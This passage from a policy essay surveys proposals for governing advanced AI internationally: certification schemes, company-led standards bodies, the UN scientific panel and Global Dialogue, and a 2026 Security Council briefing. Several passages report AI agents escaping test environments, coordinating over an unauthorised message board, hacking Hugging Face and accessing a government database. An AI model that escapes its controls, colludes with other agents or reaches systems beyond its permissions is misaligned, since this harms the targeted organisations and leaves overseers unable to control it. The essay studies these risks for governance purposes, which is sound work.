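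Chinese developers have a very large home market, so losing foreign customers would hurt them less than the company in the first example. Refusing to sell them chips would also add less pressure, because the United States already restricts those exports. A ban on Chinese AI services alone would therefore be weak, though members could afford it. A ban on all goods made with Chinese AI would be much stronger, but it could cover a large share of the world's electronics, so few governments would want to apply it. If a Chinese company had published the model's files, businesses in member states could run it on their own computers without importing anything that customs officers could stop.

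Certification thus works best against countries that need the others more than the others need them. It would still discourage developers from moving to countries with lax rules, and it would stop smaller states from lowering their standards to attract AI companies. But it could not hold the two leading countries to a standard they had not already decided to keep.

### Accident records and borders

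Aviation regulators know a lot about why aircraft crash, because investigators have studied thousands of accidents. AI developers have had some security failures and other incidents, but there has been no AI catastrophe to investigate. A short record without catastrophes is weak evidence of safety. If 100 advanced models had been released without a catastrophe, and each carried the same independent risk, that risk could still be almost 3% per model (at 3%, the chance of 100 safe releases would be about 5%). It would take about three million safe releases to show with the same confidence that the risk was below one in a million. Models also differ from each other more than flights of the same aircraft do, and a new model may be dangerous because it can do something its predecessors could not.

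Developers therefore have to guess which tests matter. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei admits that this has gone wrong at Anthropic, the AI company he leads. He writes that when safety requirements are a fixed list, rules that hardly matter can take up 95% of the effort while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar gap in a framework that OpenAI proposed in June, which specified its legal structure in much more detail than its measurement methods, its thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. Compulsory incident reporting would help build a record of failures, except those that leave no one able to report them.

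AI companies, like airlines, want to do business abroad, which gives foreign governments some influence over them. But an airline needs a foreign government's permission to land in its country, whereas a developer can earn a great deal from a model, or use it for its own research, without any foreign government's permission. Chips are the part of the AI business most like aircraft, because they have to cross a border to reach most countries. Restrictions on chip exports may therefore work better than the import bans that Trager and colleagues put first, although restricting exports affects only future computing power.

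Aviation also had an easier political start, because all the great powers want airliners to arrive safely and none gains much by keeping its safety methods secret. Trager and colleagues accept that the interests of powerful states diverge more over AI, and that some governments might use the organisation to find out what a rival's companies can do. They are therefore unsure whether it should belong to the United Nations. Their alternatives are an independent non-profit organisation, like the one that manages internet domain names, and a partnership of governments, companies and other groups.

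### Three chief executives and a standards body

In the summer of 2026 the heads of the three leading Western AI companies each proposed a system of outside testing. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei's proposal is modeled on the FAA, Demis Hassabis's on a financial regulator and Sam Altman's on the IAEA.

Amodei's June plan is the strictest on domestic regulation. Independent evaluators would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The evaluators could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a release, but only because of these four dangers, and with protections against political favouritism. Amodei thinks even this may soon be too weak if AI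 comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

For the rest of the world, he wants a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their rules, share chips and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join by meeting the coalition's standards. This creates the same incentives as jurisdictional certification, but it initially excludes China, which would therefore have less reason to see the standards as neutral safety rules.

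In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed in July that the United States set up a standards body like FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which polices them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. Developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model from any country would have to pass them before it could be offered in the American market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

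Hassabis proposes choosing which models to test by their scores on benchmarks that the body would keep up to date. Unlike a computing threshold, this would not go out of date as training became more efficient. But nobody can measure a model's abilities until at least part of the training is done. A review shortly before release would also come too late if someone had already stolen the model, or if it had escaped its developer's control during internal use.

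Altman's plan, which he described in the Financial Times in July, is for an American-led international forum. It-daily's *Global rules for artificial intelligence* traces the plan to aviation standards and the IAEA. According to Axios, the forum would certify both countries and companies, and those that broke the rules could lose access to markets and models. OpenAI had already raised the idea at a lunch with G7 leaders in June. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* reports that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared it to the Financial Stability Board, an informal body of financial authorities that he once chaired.

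OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body of their own, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, in the week that Altman addressed the UN Security Council, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. They had first wanted federal supervision of the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

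The authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. A Chinese news report from October, 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, adds that the authority would support independent evaluators working inside the companies. The founders still disagreed about whether the authority should test models itself.

| Plan | Who tests or sets the tests | Who can stop a release | Who judges the United States |
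|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | National regulators, under international standards | National regulators | The international organisation |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Federal agency or authorised private evaluators | US government | Nobody specified |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | American standards body, paid for mostly by industry | Nobody at first; later, models that fail cannot enter the US market | Nobody specified |
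| Altman, July 2026 | American-led forum | Unclear; the forum can withhold certification and access | Unclear |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Body founded by three companies | No powers announced | Nobody; it deals with companies |

The planned authority is based on FINRA, which has force because American law requires most brokerage firms to belong to it and a federal agency supervises it. A developer could apparently ignore or leave the AI authority, and no public body would check whether its standards were too low. ARI argues that companies that might profit from weak rules should not write them, and that government must have the final say. The opposite worry is that the standards will be so expensive to meet that they protect the largest companies from new competitors. Hassabis tries to prevent this by exempting less capable models, but that helps start-ups only until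 they catch up. The authority could still produce tested methods that a government might later make compulsory. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* recommends a similar approach to the companies' offer to the G7.

In aviation terms, the authority, Hassabis's standards body and the testing system that Amodei wants would be equivalent to the FAA rather than ICAO. An international organisation could one day audit them, and it would need similar bodies in every country with a large developer. Because they don't need the consent of other governments, they can start much sooner than a treaty organisation, but they also place no obligations on those governments and give them no vote.

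Altman's forum would operate at ICAO's level, and the countries that supply advanced AI would refuse it to those that break the rules. In aviation, by contrast, the country receiving the flights can refuse them, so any country with an attractive market can put pressure on any other, including the United States. Most of the supply of advanced AI is American, so the forum's sanction could discipline almost every country except the United States, which would lead the forum.

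## Scientific panels and the United Nations process

Any system of inspection or certification needs some agreement about how dangerous AI is, and in 2026 the leading governments had not reached one. A scientific panel could help them reach it. Such a panel also requires less of governments than any other proposed body, since its only job is to review research and report on it. Ho and colleagues outlined four bodies in 2023, and the scientific panel is the only one that the United Nations has since created.

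### How the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works

The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988 and which now has 195 member governments. It does no research of its own. Its reports go through five steps:

1. Governments agree on an outline, and so decide which questions the report will answer.
2. Governments and other organisations nominate scientists. The Bureau, a board that the governments elect, chooses the authors, who work unpaid.
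3. The authors write a draft from published research. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. The authors have to respond to every comment.
4. The authors condense the report into a Summary for Policymakers.
5. Government delegates go through the summary line by line and change it until nobody objects. The authors are in the room and can refuse wording that the full report does not support. Governments then accept the full report as a whole, without editing it.

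Governments agreed in 2017 on the outline of the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change. Its 234 authors dealt with about 78,000 comments. A full cycle of reports takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Its author, Tony Oweke, negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

The main benefit of this procedure is that a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it later in treaty talks. The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, gave the negotiators of the 1992 climate convention a common starting point. But approval does not commit governments to act on the findings, or even to welcome them. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming. Two months later, at climate talks in Poland, the United States, Russia,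 Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

Governments can also remove material they dislike from summaries. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates deleted graphs of countries' emissions by income group because some governments feared the graphs would affect later negotiations. The data stayed in the full report, which far fewer politicians read. Oweke adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

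The delay would matter much more for AI than for climate science, where a conclusion about how carbon dioxide warms the planet is still true when the report comes out. If a panel had begun a six-and-a-half-year cycle when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it would finish in 2029. At the rate Ho and colleagues cited, the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance would fall more than a thousandfold in that time.

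### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 chose a faster method. They supported a report on the risks of general-purpose AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. About 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated advisers who commented on the drafts. Bengio and the other writers had the final say, so no government could remove material from the report.

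They published an interim version in May 2024, only six months after the summit. The first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two short updates in between. Even this pace was barely fast enough. OpenAI announced results from its o3 model after the writers had finished the first full report, and Bengio had to add a note that the results could have significant implications for AI risks.

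The report gained speed but lost political weight, because a government that has only sent an adviser can ignore the result. The first full edition came out two weeks before a summit in Paris where the American vice president, J.D. Vance, tried to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity". The phrase comes from *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), in which the White House science adviser recalled Vance's effort approvingly. Line-by-line approval might not have given the report more weight. The American government would probably have held up the text, or approved it and then declined to "welcome" it, as it did with the climate report.

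### From seven functions to two

In June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. That October, he began the UN's own process by appointing a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. Carme Artigas, a Spanish state secretary, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, co-chaired it.

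In its interim report of December 2023, the UN Advisory Body put off choosing an institution and considered what functions international governance should perform. It listed seven, ordered roughly by how much authority over states they require. Scientific assessment, near the bottom, requires hardly any. Monitoring risks and coordinating emergency responses came near the top, and holding states to agreed norms came highest. The Advisory Body suggested that incident reporting could draw on the practice of the IAEA and the World Health Organization, and it did not rule out a need for binding rules and enforcement.

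The table follows these functions through the next three documents. It combines the two that concerned spreading the benefits of AI.

| Interim report, December 2023 | Final report, September 2024 | Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | International scientific panel | Scientific panel | Panel of 40, with one main report a year |
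| Make national rules compatible | Policy dialogue twice a year | Global dialogue | Dialogue of two days, once a year |
| Harmonise standards | AI standards exchange | Appeal to standards bodies to cooperate | Possible subject of the Dialogue |
| Spread the benefits, skills, computing and data | Training network, global fund and data framework | Study of voluntary funding; working group on data | Possible subject of the Dialogue |
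| Monitor risks and respond to emergencies | No body; states might later consider an agency | No body | No body |
| Hold states to agreed norms | No body; states might later consider an agency | No body | No body |

The two highest functions were the first to be dropped, by the Advisory Body itself. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the Body considered an international AI agency and decided not to recommend one for the time being. It saw the immediate problem as a patchwork of poorly coordinated initiatives that left out most countries, and it thought a few light institutions could fix that. It also wanted a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to connect existing efforts. If the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need a stronger institution that could monitor, verify and enforce.

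The report gave examples of what might justify that step, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain. It also admitted that a response might come too late if states waited for a threat to emerge. This was a reasonable position in 2024, but it had a serious gap. The report named no one to decide when the time had come and left the decision to member states, which could always say the evidence was unclear.

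The General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the final report came out. The Compact covers digital policy in general, from internet access to data. Its negotiators had agreed on most of the text before the report appeared, and the only new AI bodies they promised were the panel and the dialogue. Instead of creating the fund, they asked Guterres to study voluntary ways of paying for poor countries' AI training. The AI office became part of a broader UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

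After nearly a year of further negotiation, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution confined both the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military uses of AI. The Panel may describe policies but may not recommend them, and the Dialogue ends in a non-binding summary by its two chairs. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the resolution vague and explains that governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles for the Panel. They also did not settle how the Panel would get its rules of procedure.

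According to the United Nations transcript, Guterres told the Security Council a month later that nuclear arms control and aviation safety prove countries can agree on rules and build institutions for dangerous technologies. He was repeating comparisons made in 2023, but the two bodies that governments had just created could not inspect or certify anything.

### The Panel's members and mandate

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 12 February 2026. Guterres had chosen them from more than 2,600 applicants. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. No more than two members may share a nationality, so the United States and China, which build nearly all the leading models, have at most four seats between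 them.

The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote in 2025, but it now asked for a recorded vote and objected that the Panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The Assembly voted 117 to two in favour. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Newsday reported that America's European allies voted in favour. American policy had changed a great deal in the two years since March 2024, when the United States proposed the Assembly's first resolution on AI.

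Governments argued hard about the Panel's independence. Developing countries wanted states to give it some administrative guidance and have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed anything that might let a government influence it, and they largely prevailed. Almost everyone wanted to protect the Panel from technology companies, although four of its members work mainly for large American ones. Governments also limited the influence of the UN's own agencies, because those agencies compete for money and mandates. Governments refused to let the new digital office run the secretariat alone and gave the job to a group of agencies.

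| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Bureau chooses from nominees | Chair leads the writers; governments nominate advisers | Secretary-General recommends; General Assembly appoints |
| Final say on the text | Governments, for the summary | Chair and writers | Panel |
| Main reports | Every six to seven years | About once a year | Once a year |
| Faster publications | Special reports | Short updates | Thematic briefs |
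| Main audience | UN climate talks | AI summits | Global Dialogue |

The Panel's procedure is closer to that of the International AI Safety Report than to that of the IPCC. Governments chose its experts together, which gives it some of the IPCC's standing, but they do not approve what it writes. Oweke warns that policymakers may ignore the findings of a panel with no link to governments. For AI, that risk seems better than a seven-year cycle, particularly as the United States could veto any text that needed consensus.

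### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue. The panel's members wrote it in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, security, human rights, child safety and the management of AI systems. It chiefly warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

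The report also describes a dilemma for governments, which need good evidence before they regulate AI but may have lost the chance to act by the time they get it. This is similar to the Advisory Body's worry about waiting for a threat. It is also a problem for the Panel, whose job is to summarise existing research. The longer the Panel waits for good studies, the more likely it is to describe models that companies have already replaced.

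Bengio co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. When the report came out, he said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also led, had described the same dilemma about evidence in 2025, so the agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it would be if different people had led them.

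The Panel uses thematic briefs to respond quickly to events. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The Panel published an account of the incident as the General Assembly opened in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two months is very fast for an international scientific body. However, the briefs get less scientific review than the annual reports, so they are more likely to contain mistakes, which governments that dislike the Panel would use against it.

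### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, while *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. By either count, far more countries took part than in any G7 meeting or AI safety summit.

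Guterres opened it with four priorities, which were safety, human rights, capacity and transparency, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired the meeting and published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

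- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build skills as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, connectivity and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, so poorer countries need sustained investment and cooperation.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
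- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Almost any government could agree with these statements without changing its behaviour. None of them repeats the Panel's warning about safeguards, although the Panel had presented it at the same meeting. They also contain nothing about inspection, limits on training, or what should happen if a company loses control of a model.

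Even human rights divided the participants more than the summary suggests. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements by Turkey, Japan, or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to international human rights law. The statements also said very little about where states should deal with AI's threats to peace and security. This is partly because the mandate, resolution 79/325, excludes military AI. But a civilian company could be the source of an escaped model or an engineered pandemic, and those dangers are within the Dialogue's scope.

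According to EJIL: Talk!, access to AI technology was the recurring theme most likely to lead to real commitments. Mitrany would have expected this, since states can take part in a shared computing centre or a training programme without giving up anything vital. For most of the states present, exclusion from AI was also a more immediate problem than superintelligence.

### The timetable for 2027

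On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea to chair the second Dialogue, which will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Panel will present its next annual report there. The new chairs have a harder task than their predecessors because they must hold negotiations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priority areas for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that, according to the first chairs, states still disagree about the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance.

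López and Tammsaar could report agreement wherever they thought they saw it, but governments will have to accept the text of the common understandings. The General Assembly could adopt a text by majority vote, the same way it approved the Panel's members. But if the United States voted against it, the text would do little to restrain American companies.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

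The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose binding obligations on every state. It had debated AI before, but its meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency that month, called the meeting and argued that AI was making dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibility for international security.

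Besides the Hugging Face attack, Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, mentions an earlier incident in May that also involved OpenAI's agents, and four cases in which Anthropic's models reached other organisations' systems during tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

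Bengio told the Council that the companies admitted the risks were catastrophic but had no convincing technical solution. He rejected their argument that competition forced them to hurry: "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He wanted licences for the most advanced AI, a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents.

Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for international standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and experts to warn each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also wanted systems that would let states evaluate the most advanced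 models. Both men said their companies would slow down if they had to. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that both companies had released new models in the week since the two men first called for a slower pace.

The United States opposed new global governance of AI. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Kratsios said worries about control were not a reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Kratsios had already said in New Delhi in February that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. At the Council's debate the previous year, he had described existential risk as an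 "ideological fixation", a remark that CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* connects with the administration's doubts about global rules.

The other permanent members disagreed among themselves. France wanted states to write common rules within the UN. Britain promised to make control of AI central to its 2027 G20 presidency and to seek a single set of global safety standards. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for cooperation but also addressed American policy, warning against cliques that force other countries to take sides. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls, with international dialogue only by consensus among governments (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

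The meeting was a briefing, and no country put forward a binding measure. The United States could have vetoed one, and Russia might well have joined it. Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in 2004, is a precedent for something like Amodei's narrow proposal. It ordered every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could require states to make AI companies test whether their models help people build such weapons. It would need no new agency, so a future American government might find it easier to accept than a standing organisation.

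The United States and China have meanwhile talked directly. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal on AI incidents in September 2026, and Axios reported that the two governments would also begin a regular dialogue on AI. Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. The American treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. A direct channel can carry a warning within hours and includes the two governments whose consent matters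 most. But other countries have no say in it, and either government can stop using it if relations worsen.

### Legitimacy and delay

Supporters of a universal forum argue that other forums leave out too many countries. The Advisory Body examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 took part in none. Those 118 have a claim to be heard, since any catastrophe would affect them too. The leading countries also have practical reasons to include them. A company could move its data centres to any country that stayed outside the rules, and governments are more likely to enforce rules they helped to write.

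The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the Dialogue as a rare opportunity while other routes to cooperation are closing.

Critics reply that a forum for everyone will agree only on uncontroversial points. Even a sympathetic account, the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), says the Dialogue's inclusiveness makes it legitimate but also makes agreement harder. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, complains that many of the UN's procedures date from the era of telegrams. The four points from Geneva fit these criticisms, because they came nearly two years after the Compact promised a dialogue and contained no decisions.

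The Dialogue has not necessarily replaced decisions. It would have done so only if governments had been ready to decide something and had postponed it because of the meeting in Geneva. In 2026 the main obstacle to limits on advanced AI was the American government, which rejected them in New Delhi and in the Security Council. Abolishing the Dialogue would not have changed its position. The more plausible drawback is that the Dialogue gives other governments an easy way to look active and occupies diplomats and experts who could have worked on something more specific. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

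Environmental treaties offer some evidence on whether to start with a small group and binding limits or with broad membership and few obligations. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in 1987. It set binding limits from the start and restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and every UN member eventually joined. Climate negotiators started in 1992 with nearly universal membership but few firm obligations, and global emissions have risen a great deal since. The comparison overstates the advantage of starting with a small group, because a few companies made most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and could sell substitutes, whereas the whole economy depended on fossil fuels. Advanced AI also comes from a few companies, but they have no safer substitute to sell.

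The ozone case suggests that a small group that includes the main producers should make the hard decisions first, and a universal body should then help spread them. That would make the UN process useful but secondary, and it would still depend on an agreement between the United States and China.

The second Dialogue could at least adopt a common definition of an AI incident, with a short list of facts that governments should report, without waiting for agreement on limits. This would need no inspectors and no new organisation. Bengio and Altman both asked for better incident reporting, and the American and Chinese governments have already set up a channel for it. Including such a definition in the "common understandings" of 2027 would give governments something they can use, whereas repeating the four points from Geneva would make the critics' case much stronger.

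## What was lost when the question changed

For Bostrom, Goertzel and Dafoe, the central questions included whether anyone should build a more powerful AI system, who should own what it produced, and who could overrule the people in charge of it. Most of the bodies proposed since 2023 would do useful work but leave these questions open. A common definition of an AI incident, for example, would help governments learn that a system had escaped its developer's control, but it would not help them settle any of these questions. How much harm this does depends on what is missing and whether governments could still add it later.

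### Five questions for four models

A lasting arrangement for a world with superintelligence would have to settle at least five matters. The table shows how far each of the usual models settles them. Its assessments apply to the existing organisations and to any AI body that closely copied their rules.

| Question | Inspection (IAEA) | Joint laboratory (CERN) | Certification (ICAO) | Scientific panel (IPCC, UN Panel) |
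|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may decide whether to build superintelligence? | No answer. States choose what to build and declare it | Partial. Members choose their own projects but cannot stop anyone else's | Partial. Each country's regulator decides for its own companies | No answer |
| Who owns the gains? | Partial. Members get help with peaceful uses | Partial. Results are public, with no profits to divide | No answer. Companies keep their profits | No answer |
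| Who can overrule a great power? | Nobody. Serious cases go to the Security Council, where the veto applies | Nobody | Partial. Other states can close their markets | Nobody |
| How can members change or end the authority? | They can amend its Statute or leave | They can amend its convention or leave | They can amend its convention or leave | Governments can change its mandate |
| What protects people from it? | It has no force of its own | It has no monopoly | It has no direct power over companies | It can only publish |

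The fourth row concerns only the agency, although it looks the most complete. States could close an AI inspectorate without taking any power away from whoever owned the superintelligence. If the authority ran the superintelligence, a vote to dissolve the authority would take effect only if the authority complied.

In the last row, the main protection against tyranny is the institution's weakness. Nobody worries that the IAEA will become a tyrant, because it cannot get its inspectors into Iran. An agency with enough power to stop a great power's AI project would lack that protection. Its designers would need others, such as courts, limited terms and divided control over its computers, and the four models offer little guidance on how to keep a powerful body in check.

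Some plans that start from these models go further. MIRI answers the first question in its draft treaty, which would forbid everyone to build superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. MacAskill specifies shares, votes, kill switches and a renegotiation date in his plan for a joint project. People who argue by analogy can therefore answer the five questions, but they have to find most of the answers outside the analogies.

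The question of who shares in AI's gains has survived best. Ho and colleagues proposed a body to give more countries access to advanced AI, and of the topics at the UN's Geneva meeting, access was the most likely to lead to real commitments. But access gives a country much less than ownership would. A country that rents a model for its hospitals benefits from it, but has no claim on the owner's profits and may lose the service if the owner changes its mind. In 2020 Bostrom and colleagues discussed whether a small share of a vastly larger world economy could pay everyone $40,000 a year. Four years later, governments at the UN could agree only to study voluntary ways of paying for AI training in poor countries.

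### Six months' warning

Suppose two great powers, A and B, each expect to have superintelligence within six months. Each fears that the other will use even a short lead to dominate it. Both belong to the inspectorate, the certifying organisation and the UN, where they have Security Council vetoes, but neither belongs to the joint laboratory.

Inspectors could visit the data centres that A and B had placed under inspection and report any discrepancy with the declarations. If A had declared its project accurately and no treaty forbade it, the inspectors would have nothing to report. If a treaty did forbid it, A might withdraw. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice, so under a treaty with the same clause, A could give notice at once and have three months to finish the work lawfully.

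The inspectors could still make an agreement between A and B easier to keep. Suppose both promise to pause, A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is secretly training anyway, and inspectors would catch a secret run 80% of the time. If they find nothing, A should lower its estimate to about 17% (0.1 ÷ 0.6). A second, independent inspection that also found nothing would lower it to about 4%. That might be enough for A to keep its promise, but the inspectors could not have ordered the pause.

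A laboratory like CERN could invite A and B to join and work together, but it would need every member's consent to admit them and two thirds of the votes to start a new programme. It could not stop either country's own project. If it followed CERN's rule on publication, it would have to give both countries any discovery that brought superintelligence closer. MAGIC, the proposed consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI, could treat both national projects as illegal, but only if A and B had already joined and agreed to the ban.

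If A's regulator had failed to apply the international standards, the certifying organisation could withdraw A's certificate. Other members would then close their markets. The AI developer in the earlier example would lose $3.5 billion of sales in six months, which is less than 2% of what Alphabet planned to invest in 2026. A government that expected superintelligence by the summer would be unlikely to give it up to avoid that loss.

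The UN's scientific panel could publish a brief on the danger, as it did about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It could not recommend a pause, because it is not allowed to recommend policies, and any military projects would fall outside its mandate. The Global Dialogue meets for two days a year, so there is about an even chance that it would not meet during those six months.

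The Security Council could issue a binding order for both states to stop, but either state could veto it. In practice, their leaders would have to negotiate directly.

A world government could have ordered a halt without anyone's consent, but comparing an imaginary world government with real agencies is hardly fair. If we imagine that A and B had already given up their armies to a common authority, we can also imagine that they had signed a strict treaty. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice of withdrawal, so neither state could lawfully leave in time. The draft would fail in a different way if A and B were the United States and China, since each could block a finding against itself. The four models fail in this case mostly because states chose to keep the power to refuse, and a new agency could have different rules without becoming a government.

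The case also shows why it helps to settle purposes early. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill considers a deal in which China lets the United States develop superintelligence alone in return for promises to share power and benefits and to respect China's sovereignty. He calls this "a hard ask" but argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. The two are equal on average, but the first is better for anyone who gains less from each additional slice. If value grows with the square root of the share received, the certain share is worth 89% as much as the whole pie and the gamble only 80%.

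This reasoning is less persuasive for governments that want power over each other, because power is relative and larger total gains don't create more of it. Even so, A and B could discuss such a deal much more easily if someone had already worked out how to divide the gains and make the promise credible. They would have little time to do that in the last six months.

### The argument for a loss

Someone who thinks the change of question did lasting harm could argue as follows:

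1. Early institutions constrain later ones.
2. The institutions that people now propose fix tasks and leave purposes open.
3. The time in which to choose purposes is short.
4. Therefore governments may never choose them together, and whoever controls the first superintelligence will choose by default.

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) sets out, and then tests, several reasons political scientists have for believing the first premise. Negotiating a new organisation takes a great deal of effort, so states often put up with a mediocre one. Governments learn how to use an organisation and adapt their laws to its rules, and replacing it would waste that work. Adding a new subject to an existing agency's work is also easier than founding another agency. And officials whose original task has disappeared tend to look for a new one. Realists, who think that organisations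 merely reflect the interests of powerful states, expect much less inertia.

The second premise is largely true, but a task can imply a purpose that nobody has stated. The IAEA's exemption for the five recognised nuclear powers, for example, implies that those five will keep their bombs. An AI inspectorate that exempted the United States and China would similarly imply that only those two should build superintelligence. An agency with an unstated purpose seems more worrying than one with no purpose, because governments might accept that purpose without debating it.

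The third premise depends on forecasts. OpenAI expects AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, and if that leads quickly to superintelligence, governments have perhaps a few years. If progress slows, they will have time to found agencies now and discuss their purposes later. A successful agreement to slow down would also give them more time, which is a good reason to work on inspection even for people who care mainly about the end state.

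The conclusion also requires that the search for agencies displaced work on end states. This is hard to show because very few people worked on end states before 2023, and ambitious proposals continued to appear afterwards.

### How scholars stopped discussing world government

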